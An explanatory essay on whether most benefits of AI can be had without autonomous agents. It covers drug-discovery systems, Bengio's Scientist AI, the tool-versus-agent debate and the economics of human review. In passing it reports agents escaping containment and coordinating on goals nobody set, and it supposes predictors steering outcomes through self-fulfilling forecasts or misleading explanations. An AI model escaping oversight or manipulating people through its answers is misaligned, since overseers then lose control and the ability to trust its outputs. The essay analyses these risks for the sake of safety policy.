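# Whether most benefits of advanced AI can be captured without autonomous agents

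## What an agent restriction would rule out, and how benefits are counted

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one. Other AI systems only answer questions or make predictions, and people decide what to do with the output. AI companies now build and sell agents, and some researchers want to restrict or forbid them, mainly because they fear that people could lose control of very capable ones. A restriction would sacrifice some of the benefits of AI, and researchers disagree about how much would be lost. Some think AI that predicts and explains could deliver most of what people want, such as new medicines and faster science. Others think much of the value comes from handing over long stretches of work to AI. Those with an intermediate view would allow agents within fixed limits.

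### One task, three ways of doing it

In the simplest kind of AI drug search, the system answers a question and stops. The nonprofit Every Cure, for example, looks for new uses of existing drugs. Its software gathers biomedical data into a knowledge graph, which links related drugs, genes, proteins and diseases, and trains models on it to estimate how likely each approved drug is to treat each known disease. According to Every Cure's *Matrix Project*, the output is a table of about 60 million drug-disease pairs, each with a "treat score", which physicians then examine. *MATRIX*, an account of the programme by the US health research agency ARPA-H, says the search is this broad because many diseases share mechanisms, so 3,000 approved drugs might help with some of the 9,000 diseases that lack a treatment.

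In *Every Cure* (Marrs-Riggs and Roche, 2025), the organization's founder, David Fajgenbaum, says that the first drug his team recommended from these scores went to a patient about to enter hospice care, who has since spent two years in remission. One case cannot show how often a high score is right. Fajgenbaum also stresses how much work remains after the prediction. People do the laboratory work, run the clinical trials, and deal with regulators, insurers and manufacturers.

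A more active system proposes each experiment and waits for scientists to run it. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Scientists gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, listed ten possible disease mechanisms and recommended a laboratory test of whether drugs make certain cells in the retina better at engulfing debris. It then ranked 30 existing drugs. The scientists tested five candidates from the top of the list, replacing one of the suggested materials with fluorescent beads they already had, and uploaded the data. Robin analysed the results and produced a new list, from which the scientists tested ten more. The best performer was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan. Both Robin's analysis and a human analysis found that it increased engulfing, but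 Robin's put the increase at 7.5-fold and the human one at 1.75-fold, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The drugs were tested only in cells, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version of the paper published in *Nature*, notes that the treatment still needs preclinical tests and trials.

In the most autonomous arrangement, a person states the goal and the system runs the project. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) presents software that takes a request in everyday language, selects scientific tools, reviews their results and adjusts the next steps. One request can start calculations for a whole collection of molecules. *MADDIE* (Liu, Averly and colleagues, 2026) uses a central agent to direct four others, which identify promising molecules, improve them, handle synthesis and evaluate the results. Fármaco's screening is computational, but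 a system can also propose laboratory experiments and use each result to choose the next one. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology did this with brewer's yeast and very little human intervention, using Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery.

### The components of agency

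These systems differ in more than one respect at once, and a rule has to pick out one of the differences. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, break agency into three components, each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is knowledge, together with the ability to learn, remember and reason.
- Affordances are the means of acting that a system has, such as internet access, money or laboratory equipment. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances.
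- Goal-directedness is the holding of preferences about the world, so that, all else being equal, one outcome ranks above another. A chess program has it, because it works towards winning. A classifier whose training only fits it to the data does not, but it acquires a preference if its designers arbitrarily give one class double weight.

Bengio and colleagues claim that dangerous agency needs intelligence, affordances and goals, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Removing intelligence would leave narrow systems, such as one that drives a car or operates a drug-discovery robot, but would give up the general capability from which people expect the largest gains. The practical choice is therefore between removing affordances and removing goals, which lead to quite different rules.

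A rule that removes affordances would let developers train a model however they like, as long as the model can only answer. It would allow an ordinary chatbot with its tools disconnected, even if training had given the chatbot goals. A rule that removes goal-directedness would forbid the same chatbot, because its developers have usually trained it to follow instructions and to earn good ratings from people, and Bengio and colleagues count both kinds of training as sources of goals. This second rule would allow a predictor, a system whose only output is the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. It might still allow the predictor after someone connects it to the world. A user can repeatedly ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer and feed back what happened, and a scaffold, meaning ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly, can automate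 the whole cycle. A rule about training therefore does not by itself prevent agents.

### Three possible restrictions

Published proposals fall roughly into three groups. One group restricts how developers make a model, by banning training towards goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict version for a predictor called Scientist AI. Its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, which excludes any reinforcement learning (training by reward) that would instil a preference about the future. The system can still act, but any agency a task requires comes from scaffold code that people can inspect, and a guardrail withholds outputs when the predicted risk of harm is too high. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower legal ban, which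 would forbid developers to build "sufficiently capable" agents that plan over long periods but would not restrict weaker agents.

An approval rule requires a person to agree before a model acts, however the model was trained. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, with the user's role ranging from operator to observer, so the same model could work with or without such a rule. How much the rule slows research depends heavily on what counts as an action. Robin went through some 550 papers and ran its own analysis code between one human decision and the next. A project like Robin's would lose almost nothing if only laboratory experiments needed approval, but if every search and every piece of code needed it, a scientist would spend much of the day approving trivial steps.

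A limit on open-ended autonomy is the loosest of these rules. It lets people delegate a multi-step task and judge the result, as long as the task, the tools or the permitted actions have fixed bounds. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. Multi-step agents are one level lower on their scale: people decide what functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. Osogami (2025), in *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, would also tie regulation to how far a system operates on its own.

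Applied to the search for a drug, the rules give different results:

| Restriction | Scoring drugs against diseases | Proposing experiments for people to run | Running the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training towards goals | Allowed | Allowed with a predictor, but not with ordinary chat models | Allowed only if scaffold code, and not the model, supplies the goal |
| No action without approval | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
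| No open-ended autonomy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed within fixed bounds |

Robin runs on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its makers would have to rebuild it under a ban on training towards goals, even though people ran every experiment. Under an approval rule, they could keep it as it is.

The forgone benefit is the benefit of AI with agents minus the benefit of the best AI that a restriction allows. For drug discovery, it is close to zero under a limit on open-ended autonomy, provided the bounds are generous. Under an approval rule, it equals the time and labour a self-running project would have saved, plus any drug that only such a project would have found. Under a ban on training towards goals, it depends on how capable a predictor can become without that training, which is an unsettled technical question. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about drug discovery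 and still disagree about whether most benefits can be captured "without agents", because they have different rules in mind.

### Four measures of benefit

To measure benefits, economists and policymakers usually start with gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. AI developers' revenue is a narrower measure and easier to observe. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Health benefits have their own units, such as deaths averted or years of healthy life.

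These measures differ widely for the AI tools people already use. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 2,000 American adults in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate an average value of $124.50 per user per month. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this gives a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year. The main vendors' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a later survey that raised the surplus estimate to $183 billion by July 2026. Little of this surplus appears in GDP, because most users pay nothing. Brookings' *Counting AI* adds that conventional accounts also miss benefits that spill over from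 one firm to another.

The surplus figure is less certain than its precision suggests, because the choices were hypothetical and a minority of users account for most of the total. Half said they would give up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. The total also doesn't measure the value of agents, because the survey asked people about giving up every AI tool, whereas an agent restriction would remove only some uses.

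Measures of benefit can diverge widely when a cure is cheap. Fajgenbaum told Marrs-Riggs and Roche that repurposing a drug costs less than 1% as much as developing a new one, and that nobody makes money from it if the drug, dose and formula stay the same. Suppose a predictor identifies an old generic tablet that cures a disease which kills 10,000 people a year, and that a course costs $100. The tablet saves 10,000 lives a year, but sales come to $1 million, too little to notice in the GDP of a large country. If each patient previously needed $50,000 of hospital care, measured spending on the disease falls by $500 million, although survivors who return to work add some output back. The developer, if it is a nonprofit like Every Cure, earns nothing. Consumer surplus is very large in principle, since patients would pay far more than $100 to live, but a survey about chatbots would not capture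 it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimate leaves out changes in the rate of scientific discovery.

The choice of measure can therefore affect the answer. If agents turn out to do mostly paid work for firms, while predictors mostly inform doctors and scientists, a restriction will appear to give up much of AI's benefit when measured by GDP or revenue, but little when measured by lives saved.

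### Loss, delay and the baseline

An agent restriction would delay some benefits without preventing them. A benefit is lost permanently only if no permitted method ever produces it. For example, a team that approves each step may find a drug two years later than a self-running laboratory would have, but everyone who falls ill after that gets the same treatment.

This distinction does little for the people who needed the drug in the meantime. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, macular degeneration has left some 600,000 Americans legally blind. The loss of sight is irreversible, so a treatment that arrives five years late is too late for anyone who goes blind in those years. Long delays also happen without any restriction on agents. Ghareeb and colleagues list drugs whose new use came between 5 and 22 years after the core insight was on record. An AI system that only connected published findings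 could shorten such delays, and this would count as a benefit of non-agentic AI.

The monetary loss from a delay depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose a restriction keeps output five years behind the path it would have taken with agents. If output grows by 3% a year, the economy is about 14% smaller at any date than it would have been without the restriction. If output grows by 20% a year, it is about 60% smaller. In both cases people eventually get all the benefits, five years late. Someone who expects agents to bring very fast growth will therefore estimate a much larger loss from the same delay than someone who expects ordinary growth.

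The word "most" also needs a baseline. Suppose today's economy is set at 100, the best AI without agents would raise it to 200, and AI with agents would raise it to 500. Non-agentic AI would double today's output, which is a large gain, but it would deliver only 100 of the 400 points that AI with agents would add, or a quarter. The claim that most of the benefits remain without agents depends on this second comparison. For the claim to hold in this example, non-agentic AI would have to bring the economy above 300.

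Both baselines have problems. Today's economy already contains some agents, which companies began to market in late 2024, as Mitchell and colleagues record, so a restriction would remove some existing uses as well as future ones. The world with agents is much harder to define, because it depends on technology that does not yet exist. It also assumes that the agents work as intended. The harms that lead people to propose restrictions would reduce the 500, possibly by a great deal, but they belong in a separate account of risks.

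Any figure for the forgone benefit also rests on an assumption about compliance, which here is that every developer and country keeps the restriction. Otherwise the figure would include the customers and military advantage that those who comply would lose, and it would depend more on who cheats than on what agents can do. This assumption is demanding. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe competition between companies and between states as favouring ever more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only way out. They also hope that coordination will become easier if safer systems can supply many of the same benefits, in which case the size of the forgone benefit would help determine whether a restriction could hold.

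## The case that prediction and explanation are enough

The most optimistic view of restricting AI agents is that little benefit would be lost, because the valuable part of an AI system's work is finding out what is true and what would help, and people can do the rest. Holden Karnofsky made an early version of this argument in 2011 and 2012. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has since built a research programme around a similar idea.

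### Computing an action and carrying it out

Researchers at the Singularity Institute expected that a machine far more intelligent than people would act to maximize some goal, and they worked on making that goal harmless. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, thought the institute's work important. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was evaluating the institute. The two discussed by phone and email whether such a machine had to act at all (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky argued that if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers could have it report the results and stop.

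His model was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. The user can change the settings to get another route, or ignore the advice.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that a tool and an agent differ only in the last step of a program. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose either last step if they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all existing software. For example, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed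 its top candidates with a score for each.

Karnofsky argued that a tool can be as intelligent as an agent. The program he sketched for Tallinn loops through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores that outcome against what the user wants, and reports the best action. Only the prediction function would have to do something that people and computers could not do at the time. Karnofsky thought a sufficiently good predictor might help its user "cure every disease". If he is right, the program would be just as good at finding a cure whether it reported the best action or executed it.

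Karnofsky's version of a tool works with the data it has, and if more would help, it recommends what to collect and explains why. He accepted that people could stop reviewing certain proposals for collecting data once experience had shown that they worked as intended. Even this early defence of tools therefore allowed some automatic action.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, disputed the claim that software normally advises and waits. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds, without human approval. Designers leave people out of these decisions because human advice costs too much or adds too little. The examples do not show that recommending an action and taking it are inseparable. A car could display a recommended fuel mixture, but no driver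 could act on it in time.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio told Business Insider in 2025 that AI for science and medicine "is not agentic". The best-known example in his favour is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Researchers decide what to do with its predictions. Hosseini (2026) also brings up AlphaFold in *Does science need autonomous AI?* Bengio's remark no longer describes all research, since the yeast experiments at Chalmers ran with very little human intervention. Whether science *needs* agents, though, depends on whether a non-agentic system can also do what AlphaFold does not, such as inventing explanations and deciding what to test.

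Scientist AI, the predictor that Bengio has proposed, is meant to explain as well as predict. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide it into a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain a set of observations. Each theory consists of statements about causes and effects. The model keeps many theories and gives each a weight proportional to the probability of the observations if the theory is true, multiplied by a prior probability that favours short theories. The prior halves with every extra bit in the theory's description. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore has a prior 1,024 times lower, and must make the observations 1,024 times more probable to get the same weight.

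The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. It calculates this by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose two theories explain a drug's record equally well, but one implies a 60% chance of liver damage in a certain patient and the other implies none. The inference machine should return 30%. A system that used only one of the theories would return 60% or zero, and the doctor would not learn that the evidence supported both theories equally. Bengio and colleagues think that ordinary training methods often produce this overconfidence.

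The design also separates what is true from what people have written. If a paper states that a drug works, the system treats this as evidence that someone wrote the sentence. It then estimates separately whether the drug works, and considers the author's motives as one possible cause of the statement. This would help a doctor faced with conflicting studies even if the system did nothing else.

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to help researchers "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", including in health care. But they claim only that people could have "many of the benefits of AI" without extreme risks, not most of them, and they accept that many tasks people perform would require agency. They do not estimate what share of the benefits would remain without it.

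They also had no finished system to test. Researchers had tried the proposed methods for generating theories only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody had shown that the methods work at the scale of the largest AI models. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, had raised $30 million by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), which described Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI agents. LawZero's 2026 formal paper addresses the separate question of whether such a predictor can be both capable and free of goals.

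### How a predictor could choose experiments

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The system starts from existing data and produces competing theories, each with a probability. It then proposes experiments, favouring those whose results would best distinguish between the theories. A guardrail, which can be another copy of the system, rejects dangerous or unethical proposals. People run or simulate the chosen experiment and add the results to the data. The new results change the probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

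A small invented example shows how the choice of experiment works. Suppose a drug slows a disease in mice, and there are two equally probable explanations: the drug blocks a certain enzyme, or it calms the immune system. The laboratory can afford one of two experiments:

- It can try the drug on a second strain of ordinary mice. The drug has a 90% chance of working if the enzyme explanation is true, and an 80% chance if the immune explanation is true.
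- It can try the drug on mice bred without the enzyme. If the drug works by blocking the enzyme, it has nothing to block in these mice, and its chance of working is only 10%. If it works through the immune system, the chance is still 80%.

When one explanation has probability *p* and the other 1 − *p*, the uncertainty between them, in bits, is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It equals one bit at even odds and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information from an experiment is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

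In the mice without the enzyme, the overall chance that the drug works is the average of 10% and 80%, which is 45%. The enzyme explanation contributes 5 of those 45 percentage points, so if the drug does work, the probability of that explanation falls to 5/45, or 11%. If the drug fails, the probability rises to 45/55, or 82%. The same method gives the other rows:

| Experiment | Result | Chance of result | Probability of enzyme explanation afterwards | Uncertainty left |
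|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second ordinary strain | Drug works | 85% | 53% | 0.998 bits |
| Second ordinary strain | Drug fails | 15% | 33% | 0.918 bits |
| Mice without the enzyme | Drug works | 45% | 11% | 0.503 bits |
| Mice without the enzyme | Drug fails | 55% | 82% | 0.684 bits |

On average, 0.986 bits of uncertainty remain after the test on ordinary mice and 0.603 bits after the test on mice without the enzyme. The expected gains are therefore 0.014 and 0.397 bits, so the second test should provide about 28 times as much information. The drug will probably work in ordinary mice whichever explanation is true, so someone who only wanted a positive result would choose that test, but a success would reveal almost nothing about which explanation is correct.

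This calculation needs predictions but no preference about whether the drug works, which is why Bengio and colleagues believe it could replace agents trained by reward in scientific discovery. Suppose the laboratory reports that the drug failed in the mice without the enzyme. The enzyme explanation now has a probability of 82%. If errors in the two runs are independent, the expected information from repeating the test is only 0.26 bits, so the system might propose a different experiment.

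Real research involves too many possible experiments to list in a table, so Bengio and colleagues would train one neural network to propose experiments and another to estimate how informative each would be. The second network would learn from many synthetic cases. To create each case, the system would draw a candidate experiment, then a theory according to its current probability, then a result that the theory predicts. Laboratories would run only the experiments that people select.

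The method has two limits. First, it ranks experiments by how much they would reveal, without considering their cost or whether the knowledge would help anyone, so people have to weigh those things. In the example, the experiment on mice without the enzyme is better value as long as it costs less than 28 times as much as the alternative. Second, the ranking depends on which theories the system has found. If the drug works in some third way, either experiment could raise the probability of a wrong explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where the searcher can never be sure of having found the highest one. They would partly address this by giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed.

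The division of labour itself is already practical, as the work with Robin showed, although Robin is not a predictor of Bengio's kind.

### From science to development

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, makes a broader claim in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He writes that tool AI can accomplish almost everything people are currently excited about using AI for. His examples include new medicines, better energy technology, customized education and faster progress towards the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, which set targets on matters such as poverty and health. He made the same case in a talk in Lisbon, where he called artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do virtually every task, "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" (Nextgov, *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, 2024).

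Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He includes not only systems that predict and explain but also self-driving cars, which steer and brake without a person approving each action and which he expects to greatly reduce road deaths. His claim therefore supports a ban on agents less than it first appears to, because someone could accept all his examples and conclude that society needs narrow agents but not general ones.

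He also gives no figures. He argues that general AI would add little at present to what tool AI can deliver, and that waiting a couple of decades for a safe version, if necessary, will be worthwhile.

Bengio still held in 2026 that non-agentic AI was the safer path. *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, the abstract of his talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, again proposes systems that try to understand the world without pursuing goals. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, he has told an industry audience that such systems could still help with medical and climate problems. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed recent incidents in which agents escaped containment and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. These incidents are evidence about the risks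 of agents and strengthen his reasons for wanting an alternative, but they don't show how much agents are worth.

Bengio has also changed his position on agents. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview recorded that April, reports that Bengio now believes an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that published the interview, Bengio thinks these agents might even be more capable than today's because they would reason better. If he is right, society could use predictors first and add agents built on them later, so much of the benefit of agents would be delayed rather than lost. Wiblin adds that critics argue the approach may prove less solid in practice or arrive too late to matter.

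### What the argument assumes

The argument is strongest where knowledge is the scarce input. If a disease has no known treatment, a system that identified one would supply most of what patients lack. But someone with a thousand invoices to process already knows how to process them and wants the work done. In his own ICLR abstract, Bengio attributes the rapid growth in agents' abilities partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks, which suggests that many buyers need labour more than knowledge. Even in medicine, labour can become the scarcer input. Once Every Cure has scored 60 million drug-disease pairs, further predictions may be worth less than more people to run trials.

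People must also be able to carry out what the system recommends. A route is of little use to someone who cannot drive. Recommendations from a very capable system might be harder to use, because people may be unable to tell whether they are sound. Yudkowsky describes a system that recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will supposedly cure cancer. The system might give an explanation that no scientist could verify when asked why.

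Tegmark gives a partial answer in his Lisbon talk, where he argues that checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. He proposes that a powerful but untrusted AI write a piece of software together with a proof that it meets the users' requirements, so that people need to check only the proof. The protein in Yudkowsky's example would not come with a proof, but scientists could make it and test it in cells and then in animals. They would not have to understand why it worked, just as doctors have used many drugs before anyone knew how they worked. Testing is harder for advice that people can follow only once, such as a plan for reorganizing a country's electricity supply. In such cases, people must either trust the AI's explanation or proceed in small steps.

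Finally, the burden of acting through people must be small compared with the value of the task. That burden depends heavily on the speed of the work. Suppose the cells in an experiment take fourteen days to grow, and a scientist needs one more day to set up the experiment and report the result. Automating the scientist's part would shorten the cycle from fifteen days to fourteen, or by 7%. Now suppose a software task takes 500 steps of two seconds each, or about 17 minutes. If a person adds 30 seconds to each step, the task takes almost four and a half hours, which is 16 times as long.

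According to the subtitle of Hosseini's article, human-centred science is slower, but autonomous AI might do more harm. How much slower depends on the field. People add little delay when the speed of research depends mainly on cells, patients or crops, but they could add a great deal when most of the work happens inside a computer, unless a restriction on agents still lets ordinary programs carry out the steps.

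### When advice changes the world

Some critics doubt that a system that only gives advice is really different from an agent, since it changes the world through the people who follow its advice. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system that only answers questions can affect the world this way, and that this would be dangerous if the system had goals of its own. For instance, a system trained to be accurate over the long run could improve its record by giving answers that made the world more predictable.

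A system can cause harm even if all its predictions are accurate. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a bank is to fail this month and intends to publish the answer. If the forecast is 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If the forecast is 90%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. Either forecast is correct once published, so a system that can choose between them can change how likely the bank is to fail while remaining accurate.

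Yudkowsky argues that the same problem affects explanations. A tool that explains its plans must choose among possible explanations, and the criterion for choosing is hard to specify. If it scores explanations by their eventual outcomes, a false statement that leads people to a good outcome may score well. If it scores them by how accurate people's beliefs end up, it may favour statements that cause people to make them true. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a program instructed to display its calculation, but Yudkowsky's point is that deciding what to display is a difficult design problem.

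Bengio and colleagues reply that having effects does not make something an agent. Weather forecasts change what millions of people do, but a forecasting model does not choose its forecasts to change behaviour. They propose several measures to keep Scientist AI from choosing its answers for their effects. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. Each question has one correct probability, which leaves the system no room to choose between answers. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it cannot pursue a plan across conversations.

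The proposed solution is for the regulator to ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever sees the answer. Depositors cannot react to a forecast they never see, so the self-fulfilling answer no longer applies and 5% is the only correct one. A separate copy of the system, which has no influence on the answer, can then estimate whether publishing it would do harm. If so, people can withhold it.

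Making predictions as if nobody will see them has little drawback in most of science. The shape of a protein, for example, does not depend on what anyone predicts about it. The drawback is greater when a prediction can change people's behaviour. Suppose a health ministry publishes a forecast of how many people will catch influenza this winter, and the forecast persuades many people to get vaccinated. If the forecast assumes that nobody will see it, it will be too high. The ministry would have to ask separately about the effects of vaccination and make its own estimate of how the public will respond.

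The reply is weakest when users ask for plans. Bengio and colleagues concede that the risks of goal-seeking could return if people ask the system to produce plans of action, even though its training involved no reward. Proposing experiments is a mild case. The easiest way to gain information may be to tamper with its source, so the researchers would have to exclude such methods. Karnofsky's tool raises the problem more directly because its whole output is a recommended action. A cautious user could instead propose several plans and ask the system what each would lead to. That keeps the choice with people, but the system would compare only plans that someone had already thought of, and Karnofsky expected much of the value of a very intelligent tool to come from finding better ones.

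## The case that most value comes from delegated action

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a useful tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses the same example to argue that people want to be at their destination, preferably without driving, rather than to get good advice about a route. An investor likewise wants profit, and has little use for excellent advice about a share that is worth buying for only a few microseconds. If Gwern is right, advice is only part of what people want, and restricting agents would leave them to do the rest themselves.

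### The speed limit of a human step

Gwern adds that a person in the middle of a process limits how fast the whole process can run. The reasoning comes from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part a machine can speed up, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole task becomes.

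Suppose a task takes ten hours, and a person spends one of them reviewing and approving steps. If AI does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes about five minutes. With the hour of review, the whole task takes about 65 minutes, which is 9.2 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the review would still take an hour, so the task can be sped up at most tenfold. If review takes five of the ten hours, the limit is twofold.

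| Speed-up of the AI's part | Whole task, if review takes 1 hour of 10 | Whole task, if review takes 5 hours of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 2 times |

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the trading program can never make decisions more than twice as fast. Review also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI improves. An hour of review hardly matters when the AI's part is slow, but it accounts for almost all the time once that part takes five minutes.

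The same figures look less severe if we measure labour saved. When a ten-hour task needs one hour of review, the person saves nine hours, which is 90% of what an agent without any review would save. When it needs five hours of review, the person saves half. A firm with a fixed amount of work might therefore be content with AI that needs approval, but a firm that wants a hundred times as much work done would not, because at one hour per task it would need a hundred hours of review.

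People who delegate also usually check the result. If checking a finished 10-hour task takes 40 minutes, a rule that requires an hour of review adds only 20 minutes, and removing the rule raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 15. The benefit lost to the rule depends on those extra 20 minutes, not on the full hour. Under Amdahl's law, every other slow step, such as waiting for cells to grow, also limits the speedup.

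Trading is a poor guide to what society would lose by restricting agents, because a fast trader profits mainly by being faster than other traders. If everyone followed the same restriction, all traders would slow down together and much of the loss would disappear. The same is true of Gwern's military example, in which the United States moves towards autonomous drones to stay ahead of Russia and China. Gwern's main point is that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. That matters for whether a restriction would last, but not for how much society would lose if everyone followed it. Society would still lose where speed is valuable in itself, as in stopping a cyberattack or rerouting power during a blackout.

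Gwern also argues that agency makes a system better at learning and inference. If so, restricting agency would also make the system's advice worse.

### When people make the result worse

Human approval can lower quality even when time doesn't matter. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players relied mainly on the program, but still helped a great deal by picking among its suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

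A chess program can prove itself over thousands of games with a clear winner, which is rare in ordinary work. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested something closer to ordinary work. They had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

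- An Advisor proposed a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A Coach commented on the move the player had planned.
- A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also ignore the AI on any turn. The researchers scored each group by the share of the maximum gain from trade that it achieved. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had averaged 0.537. Access to the Delegate raised the score by 0.084. The Advisor added 0.006 and the Coach 0.026, but the researchers could not distinguish either gain from zero. Yet 44% of the players said they would choose the Advisor for another game, and only 19% the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter", in which players changed or ignored good proposals and went back to cautious swaps that looked fair.

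The evidence is suggestive at best. The Delegate's effect had a *p*-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after correction for three comparisons. Players had only 60 seconds for each proposal and the model used about ten, which left little time to consider the Advisor's suggestions. The filter also cannot be the whole explanation. Players made about as many accepted offers with the Advisor's help as with the Delegate's, and those offers were nearly as valuable. The difference came from offers that players made unaided, which were better in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's proposals improved the trades available to everyone, which would mean that delegation also benefits people who don't delegate.

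### Labour, research and growth

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's benefit will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. They were responding to the heads of several AI companies, who expect much of the benefit to come from research and development (R&D).

Erdil and Barnett begin with growth in the United States from 1988 to 2022, when output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9% a year. Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology, grew by about 0.8% a year. It measures output per combined unit of labour and capital. They attribute 0.2 percentage points of TFP growth to private R&D and about the same to public R&D, so R&D accounts for about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. Roughly half of that growth came from giving workers more capital, such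 as machines and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

The second step compares how much output responds to labour and to R&D. In the United States, a 1% increase in labour raises output by around 0.6%, so the labour elasticity of output is around 0.6. Erdil and Barnett put the equivalent figure for R&D at about a fifth of that, or 0.12. If these elasticities held for large changes, AI that doubled the effective amount of labour would raise output by 52% (2^0.6 = 1.52), while AI that doubled R&D would raise it by 9% (2^0.12 = 1.09). The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so there is far more labour to automate outside R&D than within it.

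Finally, Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI could automate research first and the rest of the economy later. They looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six, such as writing articles and grant applications, required only abstract reasoning. Those six included just one of the five most important tasks. They conclude that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs, and that those jobs are worth more in total.

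This argument compares research with other work rather than agents with predictors. It supports a conclusion about agents only if AI must do the work itself to replace labour. That assumption is reasonable for an office job that involves many steps in several programs, but not for all work. Software that translates a document or reads the figures off an invoice replaces labour without pursuing a goal. A tool that lets an accountant work twice as fast adds as much effective labour as a second accountant. Part of the 52% would therefore still be achievable under a ban on agents.

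The list of tasks is also weaker evidence about agency than it looks. The eight tasks that failed the test include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and operating microscopes, which mainly require hands and equipment. A system that could only answer questions could not do them, but neither could an agent without a robot. Planning and directing a study is a better example of a task that calls for agency.

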